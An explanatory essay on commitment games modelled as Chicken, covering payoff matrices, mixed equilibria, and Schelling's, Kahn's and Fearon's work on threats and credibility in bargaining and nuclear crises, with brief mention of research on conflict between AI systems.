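# Commitment games modelled as Chicken: how simultaneous threats end in disaster

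## Chicken, threats and the commitment game

A commitment game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two parties want the same thing. Each can bind itself in advance to harm the other unless the other gives way, and must decide whether to do so before learning what the other has decided. If only one party binds itself, it usually gets what it wants, because the other must then give way or be harmed. If both bind themselves, both have to carry out their threats, and both end up far worse off than if neither had made one. Cold War strategists worried about this danger between nuclear powers, and economists have studied it in bargaining. More recently, researchers have asked whether it could arise between AI systems, which may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot.

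### The two drivers

Chicken is usually introduced as a dare in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or drive straight on. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other wins. If both swerve, neither wins but both are unharmed. If neither swerves, they crash. MathWorld's *Chicken Game*, a short reference entry, defines the game by preferences alone: each player wants the other to yield, and the outcome in which neither yields is the worst for both. Each player therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

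The payoffs below are from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. Swerving counts as cooperating and driving on as defecting. Each cell gives the payoff of the player who chooses the row, then that of the player who chooses the column.

| | Other player cooperates (swerves) | Other player defects (drives on) |
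|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (swerve)** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Defect (drive on)** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both drivers swerve, either could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by driving on, so this is not an equilibrium. If both drive on, either could lose 1 instead of 10 by swerving, so the crash is not an equilibrium either. In the two remaining cells, one driver wins by driving on while the other swerves. The winner would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving, and the loser would drop from −1 to −10 by driving on, so neither has a reason to switch. These two cells are the game's pure equilibria, meaning that each player picks one move with certainty.

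The drivers are in identical positions, so nothing in the matrix settles which of them should win. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005), the background paper to that year's economics prize, works through the same structure with two countries that dispute a territory and must each decide whether to mobilise. The Academy argues that even a tiny asymmetry in the payoffs may lead both sides to expect the country with more to gain to mobilise, in which case the other holds back. Without such a shared cue, the Academy finds a third equilibrium more plausible, in which each side is unsure what the other will do and war has a positive probability.

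In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is better known than Chicken, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to testify against the other. In Clifton's version each loses 1 if both keep silent and 2 if both testify; if only one testifies, that one loses nothing and the other loses 3. Testifying (defecting) is better whether the partner keeps silent (0 against −1) or testifies (−2 against −3), so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on international crises, explains that the two games differ only in how players rank war and defeat. Players in both games rank victory first and the status quo second, but they prefer war to defeat in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defeat to war in Chicken. The Academy likewise observes that if humiliation is worse than war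 for its two countries, their game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma and both mobilise.

Two prisoners who understand their situation perfectly will both defect, but two drivers in Chicken who understand theirs each have a strong reason to give way, and either would do so if certain that the other would not. A crash therefore needs a different explanation from mutual defection.

### Why a bare threat fails

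In Chicken, drivers do damage simply by driving on. With most threats, the harm comes later, when the threatener may have nothing left to gain from inflicting it. Clifton models this problem as a three-step game played once. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target decides whether to give in. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, at some cost to itself.

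In Clifton's illustrative payoffs for a similar encounter, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose also that both get 0 if the target refuses and the threatener does not carry out the threat. We can solve this game by working backwards from the last step, when the target has already refused and punishment cannot change that. The threatener would lose 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, so a threatener who cares only about these payoffs will drop it. The target can foresee this, and refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal, and so has no reason to make the threat.

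The ordinary definition of equilibrium does not account for this. Suppose the threatener plans to threaten and to punish any refusal, and the target plans to give in. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, because the threatener collects 5 and the target would lose 10 rather than 5 by refusing. The pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, yet it depends on a punishment that the threatener would not want to inflict if the target refused. Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame perfection, rules out such equilibria. It requires the players' plans to be an equilibrium in the whole game and in every part of it that starts at a later step, including steps the players never expect to reach. According to the Academy, Selten was inspired by Schelling's analysis of credible commitments. Under this stricter test, as Clifton puts it, rational parties who meet once never carry out threats, because the threats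 are not credible.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. Subgame perfection predicts that responders will accept any positive offer, but many experiments have found that people typically reject unfair splits, even though they lose money by doing so. Clifton treats this as equivalent to carrying out a threat that also harms the threatener. A party that expects to meet others again can also build credibility by carrying out its threats, even when each punishment, taken by itself, is a loss.

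Commitment offers a more direct solution. The threatener removes the option of backing down or attaches a penalty to it. With the payoffs above, any penalty greater than 2 would make the threatener prefer punishing to backing down. A target that knows about the penalty has to choose between losing 5 and losing 10, so it gives in. The threatener gains by making one of its own options worse, and it suffers neither the penalty nor the loss from punishing. The Academy notes that such steps work if the party cannot undo them or can do so only at a great loss; commitments that can be reversed with little loss will not win large concessions. It also warns that harmful disagreement may follow if both parties make irreversible commitments that are incompatible.

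### Threats as moves in Chicken

In principle, both sides can make commitments. Clifton proposes modelling this situation as a game of Chicken. Defecting ("commit") means committing to carry out a threat if the other party does not meet one's demand, and cooperating ("refrain") means making no such commitment. The payoffs stay the same.

Each cell of the matrix shows what happens when two parties both demand the whole of the same prize. If neither commits, then, as in the one-shot threat game, neither believes the other's threat, so neither gives anything up and both stay at 0. If only one commits, the other has every reason to believe the threat and yields, so the committed party gets 1 and the other gets −1. The crash, or mutual defection, happens when both commit. Neither can back down, so both carry out their threats and each loses 10.

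The translation assumes that the parties' demands are incompatible, since two parties who bind themselves to modest, compatible demands do not crash. It also assumes that commitments really bind. According to a footnote in the version of Clifton's agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted online as a series, the threat game's payoff table is an oversimplification because it assumes that threats are credible. The Chicken matrix has the same limitation, because a party that chooses to commit succeeds in doing so by definition.

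The most important assumption is that neither player knows of the other's move when making its own. Game theorists call such moves simultaneous even if they are days apart. The danger largely goes away if one party sees that the other has already committed, because it then compares −1 for refraining with −10 for committing too, and refrains. Each side therefore has an incentive to commit first and visibly, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If both hurry, they may end up in a commitment race, in which each tries to bind itself before it can learn what the other has done.

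The term "commitment game" also has a wider meaning. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on artificial agents, follows the economist Ludovic Renou in using it for any game with an added first phase in which the players make commitments before they act. These commitments are often benign. They can rule out threats and so encourage others to cooperate, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma two players can sustain cooperation if each commits to cooperating on condition that the other does. In Clifton's narrower commitment game, the commitments are to carry out threats, and both players would be better off if neither made any.

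### The mixed equilibrium

The two pure equilibria contain no crash. Clifton mentions the third equilibrium, in which both players randomise, without working out the probabilities, but they follow from the payoffs in a few lines. Let *q* be the probability that the other side commits. The expected payoffs are then:

- from committing: −10*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 − 11*q*
- from refraining: −1*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = −*q*

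The two are equal when 10*q* = 1, or *q* = 10%. At that value a player is indifferent between its two moves and may as well randomise. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for the other player, and in the mixed equilibrium each commits with probability 10%.

Since the players choose independently, both commit with probability 10% × 10%, or 1%. Exactly one commits and wins in 18% of cases, and nothing happens in the remaining 81%. Each player's expected payoff is −0.1 per encounter, compared with 0 if neither could commit, so the power to make binding threats leaves both worse off on average. The whole loss comes from the crash (1% of 10), because a player is as likely to gain 1 as to lose 1.

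Slantchev runs the same calculation for a crisis between two states, with the same payoffs except that each side loses 5 in a war. Each state then escalates with probability 20%, and war breaks out in 4% of potential crises. Both states in the model prefer peace to war, both know this, and neither makes an error, yet they sometimes fight. Slantchev concludes that a war plainly against everyone's interest doesn't prove that the leaders were stupid or evil. The inference seems right, but it shows only that a crash can happen without a mistake, not that crashes usually happen that way.

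In the Academy's description of the equilibrium, each country is unsure what the other will do and assigns some probability to mobilisation. On that reading, the 10% is the probability each side assigns to the other mobilising, and neither has to toss a weighted coin over a nuclear threat. The decision can depend on a minister's temper, say, or a private estimate of losses, as long as it looks random from outside.

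Both players would prefer to stay at 0, but they have no way to do so in a single round. The Academy points out that if the same parties play the game for ever and care about their average payoff, mutual restraint becomes sustainable, because each can punish a departure in later rounds. With the payoffs above, a player that breaks the truce gains 1 once, and its opponent can then hold it to −1 per round by committing in every later round. It is doubtful that this helps much where the stakes are highest. The argument depends on the players surviving a crash and playing again, and on each round's commitments lapsing before the next. Neither seems likely when the threats are catastrophic and the commitments irrevocable.

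For payoffs in general, Slantchev writes *V* for victory, *S* for the status quo, *D* for defeat and *W* for war. In the mixed equilibrium the other side must escalate with probability

*q* = (*V* − *S*) / [(*V* − *S*) + (*D* − *W*)].

The numerator is what a player gains by committing when the other side refrains. The second term of the denominator, *D* − *W*, is the extra damage the player suffers by committing when the other side has also committed. In the running example these are 1 and 9, so the fraction is 1/10.

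Slantchev dwells on an odd feature of the formula. Each player's probability of committing depends on the opponent's payoffs, because a player randomises only if the opponent's behaviour keeps it indifferent. If the crash became a hundred times worse for the first player alone, −1,000 instead of −10, that player would be no more cautious in the mixed equilibrium. It would still commit 10% of the time, while its opponent, whose payoffs have not changed, would drop from 10% to 0.1%. The player with more to lose would even do better on average, at −0.001 against the opponent's −0.1. Slantchev defends such results as what being in equilibrium means, and the mathematics is sound. But it is hard to believe that two frightened parties would behave this way, which is one reason to treat the 1% as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

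The Academy concludes from its own version of the formula that improving the loser's payoff matters as much as containing the winner's gain in reducing the risk of war. With the payoffs used here, reducing the winner's gain has a much larger effect. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 for both players lowers each side's commitment rate from 10% to about 5.3% and the probability of a crash from 1% to about 0.28%. Raising the loser's payoff by the same amount, from −1 to −0.5, lowers the crash probability only to about 0.91%. The effect is small because a crash is already much worse than yielding, and a slightly milder defeat changes that difference little.

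### When both sides guess wrong

A player in the mixed equilibrium has no particular reason to commit exactly 10% of the time, because committing and refraining have the same expected payoff when the other side commits 10% of the time. It should always commit if it thinks the other side's probability of committing is even slightly below 10%, and never commit if it thinks the probability is even slightly above.

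This can also cause a crash through what Clifton calls uncoordinated equilibrium selection, in which each party plays its part in the pure equilibrium that it wins. It can happen even if neither party is certain that the other will refrain. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit. Committing then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, while refraining has an expected payoff of −0.05. Both therefore commit and lose 10 each, although each calculated correctly from its beliefs. Two players with these beliefs are certain to crash.

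Their estimates of 5% were badly wrong. Miscoordination differs in this respect from the mixed equilibrium, in which each side's beliefs about the other are accurate. Nothing in the payoffs guarantees such accuracy between parties who meet once, under pressure, with good reasons to conceal their intentions. The risk of disaster can also exceed 1%. If each party independently has an even chance of forming an estimate below 10%, both commit in a quarter of all encounters.

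Overestimating the chance that the other side will commit does no harm. If two parties each fear a 20% chance that the other will commit, both refrain and stay at a payoff of 0, which is better for both than the mixed equilibrium. The danger in a commitment game comes from believing that the other side will probably back down. Mutual suspicion prevents conflict here, although it contributes to arms races in other models.

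### Whether a worse disaster makes the game safer

A worse crash does more harm when it happens, but it also gives each player more reason not to commit. Suppose each player loses *L* in a crash and the other payoffs stay the same. The general formula then gives a commitment rate of 1/*L*, so both players commit with probability 1/*L*², and each player's expected loss from crashes is *L* times that, or 1/*L*. In equilibrium, therefore, raising *L* lowers the probability of a crash enough that the expected loss also falls. The last column of the table shows what happens if the players keep committing 10% of the time regardless of *L*.

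| Payoff from a crash | Commitment rate in the mixed equilibrium | Probability of a crash | Expected loss from crashes, each player | The same loss if both still commit 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 20% | 4% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| −1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

At −1,000 the equilibrium probability of a crash is one in a million, and the expected loss is a hundredth of what it was at −10. Slantchev concludes that anyone who wants to preserve peace should make the status quo more valuable or war more costly. But relying on this is risky, because if commitment rates stay at 10%, as in the final column, the probability of a crash stays at 1% and the expected loss rises a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10.

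Real parties would presumably fall somewhere between these cases. If the crash payoff worsens from −10 to −1,000, both sides have to cut their commitment rates from 10% to 1% to keep the expected loss at 0.1. Cutting them to 2%, a fivefold reduction, still leaves the expected loss at 0.4, four times the old figure. The adjustment may fall short because a party set up its commitment before the stakes rose, or because the people who decide on it are not the ones who would suffer the crash.

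Higher stakes also matter when it is uncertain whether a party can commit at all. Clifton remarks that if the stakes are high enough, players who can commit will still face Chicken-like payoffs. Suppose each side independently has a 5% chance of being able to commit. If the crash payoff is −10, a party that can commit faces at most a 5% chance that its opponent will commit. That is below the 10% threshold, so the party should commit whatever it thinks the opponent intends, and if both parties can commit, they crash. If the crash payoff is −1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. A 5% risk is far above that, so the party again has to consider what an opponent who can commit would do.

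The lower threshold can also protect against wrong guesses. Two parties who each put the other's probability of committing at 5% would both commit and crash if the crash payoff were −10, but both would refrain if it were −1,000. However, the higher stakes may also change their guesses. A party may conclude that the other is sure to refrain because nobody would risk losing 1,000. Committing then yields 1 and refraining yields 0, however bad a crash would be, so the party commits. The other party can reason the same way from the same matrix.

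## 1956 to 1966: Strategists on binding oneself to a threat

If a house is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, both gain from a sale at any price in between. Each would accept a slightly worse price rather than lose the sale, and each knows that the other would too. Economists in the early 1950s could therefore show that a sale was worthwhile, but not what the price would be. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) looked for the answer in the negotiators' tactics in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He argued that a negotiator who can no longer make concessions has an advantage over one who can, because the other side must then concede or go without a deal.

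*Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces Schelling's essay to his years on the Marshall Plan and in Washington, where he dealt with negotiations over American aid to friendly governments. He extended the idea to armed conflict only after a summer in 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) reprinted the essay alongside chapters on deterrence and surprise attack. Fontaine finds some irony in the timing, because in 1960 John F. Kennedy was praising freedom of choice as a mark of American society while scholars of conflict held that a country showed its resolve by giving up some of its choices.

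### Why it can pay to lose an option

Suppose a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer gains nothing by announcing a limit of $16,000, because the buyer would still rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. In Schelling's example, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost $22,000 in all, $2,000 more than it is worth to the buyer. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have been enough.

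Schelling points out that the seller can undo this commitment by threatening the third party with a sale at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The third party would then do better to accept a small payment and release the buyer from the bet. The commitment holds only if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer has bet with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much.

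Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Just before an accident, one party may no longer be able to prevent it while the other still can. A driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible leaves the last clear chance to the other driver, who has to yield. Ordinary weaknesses can therefore become strengths in bargaining. Schelling observes that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

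### Burned bridges, agents and reputations

Armies have burned bridges behind them so that they could only go forward. Slantchev analyses a crisis where one side can do this in full view of the other before a game of Chicken begins. If it leaves the bridge standing, both sides play the mixed equilibrium, and its expected payoff in this example is −0.1. If it burns the bridge, the other side yields and it gets 1. By the same reasoning, a side should avoid burning its opponent's bridges. Slantchev notes that in the *Iliad* the Trojans repeatedly try to burn the invading Greeks' ships, which would have left the Greeks with no way to go home.

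Another method is to hand the decision to someone else. A board of directors can authorize an agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house, and then not meet again for months. The agent may also have different incentives from the principal. In Schelling's example, a motor insurer can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. Slantchev mentions serious Cold War proposals to give West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons in Europe, on the ground that the Germans would be more willing than the Americans to use them against an invasion. Delegation may also cause the deadlock it was supposed to prevent, for example if an opponent used to dictatorship refuses to believe that a legislature constrains a president.

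A party can also stake its reputation. Schelling describes union leaders who want a wage of $2, expect the employer to offer $1.60, and persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2. The leaders then cannot accept a low offer without risking their positions. Governments do something similar when they stir up public opinion against any concession, a tactic political scientists later analysed as audience costs. The tactic works only if the audience knows both the original demand and the final settlement. Schelling adds that if both sides fear a stalemate, they may try to agree on secrecy, which would prevent either from using the tactic.

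None of these methods is dependable. In a footnote to the essay, Schelling calls it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments, and describes most of the existing methods as ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he adds that nations have sometimes made sincere threats and then changed their minds.

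### Stalemate by letter

To see what perfect commitments would do, Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If buyer and seller meet face to face and each knows the other's limit, whoever speaks first wins. If the buyer speaks first and says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or lose the sale.

Schelling then has the buyer and seller bargain by letter. Each is now committed on signing a letter, but the other learns of the commitment only when the letter arrives. By the time the seller reads that the buyer will pay no more than $16,000, the seller may have signed a letter refusing anything below $19,000. Both are then stuck and there is no sale. Each has to allow for this before signing, as players in the commitment game do. Schelling notes that a party known to be unreachable may have the advantage, because news of the other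 side's commitment cannot deter it.

In this example both parties lose only the gains from a sale. A clash does more damage when they have threatened to harm each other, and Schelling returns to the problem in his discussion of threats. Commitments often become firm gradually, and each side may learn of the other's through newspapers or hearsay. Both may therefore be committed before either understands how firmly the other is. *The Strategy of Conflict* lists this as one way a major war could start, especially if backing down would leave a country militarily vulnerable even briefly.

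The essay also argues that awareness of the danger discourages parties from committing. Schelling adds that once a threat has failed to deter, but before it is carried out, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment. One side can, for example, help the other reinterpret its earlier position so that a moderate concession appears consistent with it. But different ways out favour different sides, and Schelling concedes that the parties "may be quite unable to collaborate". The Chicken matrix leaves out this stage between a threat's failure and its execution, so it overstates the danger wherever commitments can still be undone after they clash.

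### Chicken with nuclear weapons

The philosopher Bertrand Russell compared nuclear policy to Chicken in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959). He was criticizing brinkmanship, the policy of pressing an opponent by going to the edge of war, which he associated with the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He wrote that people condemn the youths who play Chicken in cars, although the youths risk only their own lives. Statesmen also risk hundreds of millions of other lives, yet each side admires its own leaders' courage and blames only the other side's leaders.

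Russell expected that both sides would sooner or later fear losing face more than annihilation. The payoff from yielding would then fall below −10, the payoff from a crash, which turns Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Russell was therefore predicting a change in what the players want, but a crash in Chicken can happen even when both players would still much rather yield than die.

While Russell wanted the game stopped, Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later co-founded the Hudson Institute, studied how countries might play it. In *On Escalation* (1965) he described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking" and compared it to Chicken, both of which the review in The New York Review of Books picked out. In Kahn's example, a skilful driver gets into the car visibly drunk and throws the steering wheel out of the window once the car is moving fast. The New Statesman comments that the game's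 logic made it rational to appear irrational, and so encouraged behaviour that increased the danger.

Kahn had already taken automatic commitment to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His imaginary doomsday machine would destroy all human life if the enemy took certain forbidden actions, with no human decision in between. This would make the threat completely credible, since nobody could lose their nerve, but Kahn rejected the machine because it could not be controlled and a fault or misjudgement would kill everyone.

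Less extreme forms of automation had the same weakness. Slantchev recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. The United States kept many bombers in the air and sent them towards their targets in a crisis. If they had needed an order to turn back, a radio failure could have started a war, so under the "fail-safe" rule they waited outside Soviet territory and went home unless explicitly ordered to attack. This lowered the risk of accidental war, but it also let an enemy stop the attack by cutting off radio contact.

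### What the steering wheel needs

A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it while still able to swerve. Kahn recognised that the tactic fails if the opponent isn't watching, or if both drivers use it.

Suppose first that the other driver does not see the steering wheel thrown away. The other driver behaves as before, so the committed driver is no more likely to win than one who drives straight on, and can no longer swerve at the last moment. If the other driver is confident of winning and stays on course, the committed driver loses 10 in a crash instead of 1 by swerving. Slantchev's example is Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device but has not told the Americans about it, so the device cannot deter them but can still go off.

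The other driver may also see the discarded wheel too late to swerve. Slantchev sees this danger in the mobilisations of July 1914. Russia could not turn a partial mobilisation against Austria into a full one once it was under way, so it ordered full mobilisation in case Germany attacked. Germany's plan required a surprise attack on Belgium within two days of starting to mobilise. Governments could see one another's preparations but had very little time to respond by holding back. Historians disagree about how far these timetables forced governments into war and how far some governments chose it, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as proof of it.

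Finally, the other driver may see the wheel in time but have no acceptable way to swerve. In Slantchev's simplified payoffs for the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union loses 10 in a war, 2 by respecting an American blockade, and 15 by leaving an American attack unanswered. It therefore backs down when faced with the blockade but fights if attacked. The blockade works because the Soviet Union moves next and can retreat at a tolerable loss. An opponent that has already thrown out its own wheel cannot retreat, so throwing out the second wheel makes the crash certain.

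Committing can be a mistake even when each of these conditions is very likely to hold. Suppose a party gets 0 if it does not commit, gains 1 if its commitment works and loses 10 if it fails. Committing is then worthwhile only if it works more than about 91% of the time. If there is a 95% chance that the other side sees the commitment in time and, independently, a 95% chance that it can still yield, both conditions hold only about 90% of the time, so the party does slightly better by not committing.

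### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat of certain disaster may also be too large to believe, particularly in a dispute over something minor. Schelling's solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, was to threaten a risk of disaster. In what he called the threat that leaves something to chance, the final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. A threatener who says only that it may retaliate admits that it has not yet decided, and the opponent will then expect it to spare itself.

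Schelling's purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel and a device that starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. The owner sets the wheel to spin once a day and shows the adversary that nothing will stop it until the adversary meets the demand. The owner has to accept a known probability of war but never has to decide to start one. Schelling also gives an everyday version with two people in a boat. One of them may not believe a threat to tip the boat over and drown them both, but will take notice if the other starts rocking it.

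Schelling argued that real crises contain their own chance mechanisms. A warning system may give a false alarm, an ally may act on its own, or a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. A limited war therefore threatens an enemy both with direct damage and with the possibility that neither side will be able to keep it limited. Schelling believed that the United States succeeded when it sent troops to Lebanon in 1958 because the move was risky. He pictured the brink of war as a slope that grows steeper, on which people may slip despite their best efforts, rather than as a cliff edge from which they choose whether to jump.

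The risk needed to make the target yield depends on the payoffs. Suppose the target loses 1 by yielding. If it refuses, a disaster occurs with probability *r* and it loses 10; otherwise it loses nothing. Refusing therefore has an expected payoff of −10*r*, which is worse than −1 once *r* exceeds 10%. This matches the threshold for committing in the simultaneous game only because of the payoffs chosen. If the target lost 2 by yielding, it would tolerate a risk of up to 20%, while the threshold for committing would rise only to about 11%.

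Later writers on crisis bargaining call this limit the target's "critical risk" and usually credit the idea to Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND. In March 1959 Ellsberg gave a series of public lectures in Boston titled "The Art of Coercion". The opening lecture, published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), starts from the same difficulty as Schelling, that threats are implausible because carrying them out is costly or irrational. To make a threat believable, a blackmailer can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler did not have to pretend to be irrational. The third lecture became *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, in which each superpower can strike or wait, and its choice depends on how likely it thinks an enemy strike is. Ellsberg warned that such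 estimates are subjective and concluded that successful blackmail is an art rather than logic.

Threatening a risk of disaster, rather than certain disaster, also reduces what the threatener can expect to lose if the target refuses. With a 12% risk, it loses 1.2 on average instead of 10. A party that would otherwise get 0 gains from making this threat if the target is more than 55% likely to yield, compared with 91% when disaster is certain. Slantchev finds a much smaller benefit in his own example. His defender will resist if it thinks the chance that its challenger will fight is at most 83% with a probabilistic threat, and at most 80% with a certain one. The challenger has a great deal to gain by fighting, so only a risk above 80% will stop it. Probabilistic threats help most in games like Chicken, where even a small chance of disaster is worse than giving way.

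But a threat that is less dangerous to make is also more tempting, and both sides may make one. If each creates an independent risk of 12%, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. The joint risk is therefore about 23%, and each side can expect to lose about 2.3, more than twice what it would lose by yielding. Even two independent risks of 6%, each too small to make the other side yield, give a joint risk of nearly 12%.

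Schelling also considered risks that continue over time, such as a 1% chance of disaster for each week the target refuses to comply. This gives both sides time to notice what the other has done and to stop, which the simultaneous game does not. It can also make refusal look attractive. Another week lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.1, while yielding lowers it by 1, so a party should hold on if it sees even a 10% chance that the other will drop its demand that week. If the standoff lasts a year, the risk of disaster reaches about 41%. Surviving the early weeks does not show that the danger was small. Schelling compares anyone who thinks it does to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and decides that the game is safe.

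### When both players take the advice

Zagare (2017), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, counts the game theorist Anatol Rapoport among the leading figures in a backlash against the use of game theory in international relations. Rapoport, who also studied Chicken in the laboratory, was among those who objected that the strategists' advice to win by commitment defeats itself when both players follow it. If throwing out the steering wheel wins, both drivers should do it, but then they will crash and lose 10 each. Two drivers who had never heard the advice might have swerved and lost nothing.

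Schelling could reply that he never recommended commitment in every situation. He described the stalemate of the two letters in the same essay that explained the tactic. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, winning means doing well by one's own values, which can include avoiding damage to both sides and does not require beating the opponent. His best answer is his remark that fear of simultaneous commitment deters commitment. A driver who expects the other to commit has good reason not to.

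This shows that commitment need not end in a crash every time, but it does not fully answer Rapoport's objection. Fear keeps a player from committing only while that player thinks the chance that the other will commit is above 10%. If both hold back so reliably that the chance falls below that, committing becomes the better choice again. Commitment is sound advice for one player whose opponent cannot also commit, but giving the same advice to both leaves them worse off on average, even in the mixed equilibrium, than if neither could commit.

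Another reason Schelling expected fewer clashes is that the two sides seldom have the same means of committing themselves. If only some people in his imaginary society belong to the cult that treats "cross my heart" as binding, and everyone knows who they are, a member can make a final offer to a non-member, who can only haggle. Two members bargaining with each other still face the original problem.

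They may solve it if something outside the payoffs indicates who should yield. Schelling had stressed such cues, now known as focal points. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, applies the idea to two people who can each claim or leave a valuable asset, a game with much the same structure as Chicken. The asset is worth 99, and a fight over it costs each of them 1. Without a shared rule, each claims it 99% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. They fight in about 98% of encounters and on average gain nothing from the asset. If custom or an arbitrator assigns the asset to one of them, the other leaves it alone to avoid a fight, and nobody has to enforce the decision. Rival nuclear powers have no arbitrator whom both must accept, and Myerson observes that each side in international conflicts has regularly failed to understand the other's idea of justice.

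Schelling's defence therefore rests largely on how hard it is to make a binding commitment. Governments must usually rely on reputations, agents and public promises, which take time to establish and leave some room for retreat. He acknowledged that in the "cross my heart" society, where anyone could make a binding commitment in a moment, the theory of bargaining would come down to game strategy and the mechanics of communication.

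## 1971 to 2012: Credibility in international crises

Advice on how to win at Chicken helps a government only if its dispute has the payoffs of Chicken and it can bind itself in a way its opponent will believe. Neither condition can be taken for granted, because governments tend to conceal how much they fear war and no court will hold them to a threat. Political scientists worked on both problems from the 1970s onwards, and later searched historical records for leaders who had actually bound themselves to carry out a threat.

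### Chicken or Prisoner's Dilemma

The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared the two games in *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics* (1971). The Prisoner's Dilemma fits a crisis if the governments would rather fight than yield, and Chicken fits if they would rather yield. Snyder and Paul Diesing developed this approach in *Conflict among Nations* (1977). *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) cites their book as the extended treatment of crisis bargaining in terms of payoffs.

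A commitment to stand firm is useful in Chicken because it makes backing down the opponent's best choice. It has no such effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the opponent would stand firm anyway. Two governments in a Prisoner's Dilemma need a believable promise to hold back, which is a different problem from making a threat believable.

The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose one has the usual payoffs, while the other would lose 15 by yielding and 10 in a war. The second government does better by committing, whatever the first does. The first can work this out, so it refrains and loses 1. This is the only equilibrium, and the government that would lose more by yielding wins without a war.

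But neither government knows how the other ranks war against yielding, and one that fears war has reason to pretend that it doesn't. Suppose each government has a 20% chance of preferring war to yielding, and its opponent knows only that figure. A government that would rather yield then faces at least a 20% risk that the other will commit. This exceeds the 10% threshold, so it does not commit. War breaks out in 4% of encounters, always between governments that both prefer war to yielding.

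If the chance is only 5%, fear no longer fully deters governments that would rather yield. In the mixed equilibrium, they commit about 5.3% of the time, which raises the total probability that each side commits to 10% and the probability of war to 1%. Some of these wars are between governments that would both have preferred to yield.

### How public threats make retreat costly

A government's ranking of outcomes can also change during a crisis, because retreating after a public threat may be worse than never having made one. Fearon (1994) built a model on this idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. At each moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon calls the crisis a war of attrition because each side waits for the other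 to give up.

Under the running payoffs, waiting can commit a leader to fight. Suppose that a leader loses 1 by yielding at the start, and that audience costs add 1 to this loss for each week of public confrontation. Backing down after four weeks then means losing 5, which is still less than the 10 lost in a war. After nine weeks the two losses are equal, and beyond that point the leader prefers to fight. If both leaders pass that point, neither will back down, although at the start both would have yielded rather than fight.

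Now suppose one leader faces a harsher public, so this leader's audience costs rise by 1.5 a week while the opponent's rise as before. This leader passes the point of no return after six weeks, when the opponent can still retreat and lose 7. An opponent who foresees this should yield at once and lose only 1. Fearon therefore finds that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both sides took them into account when they entered it.

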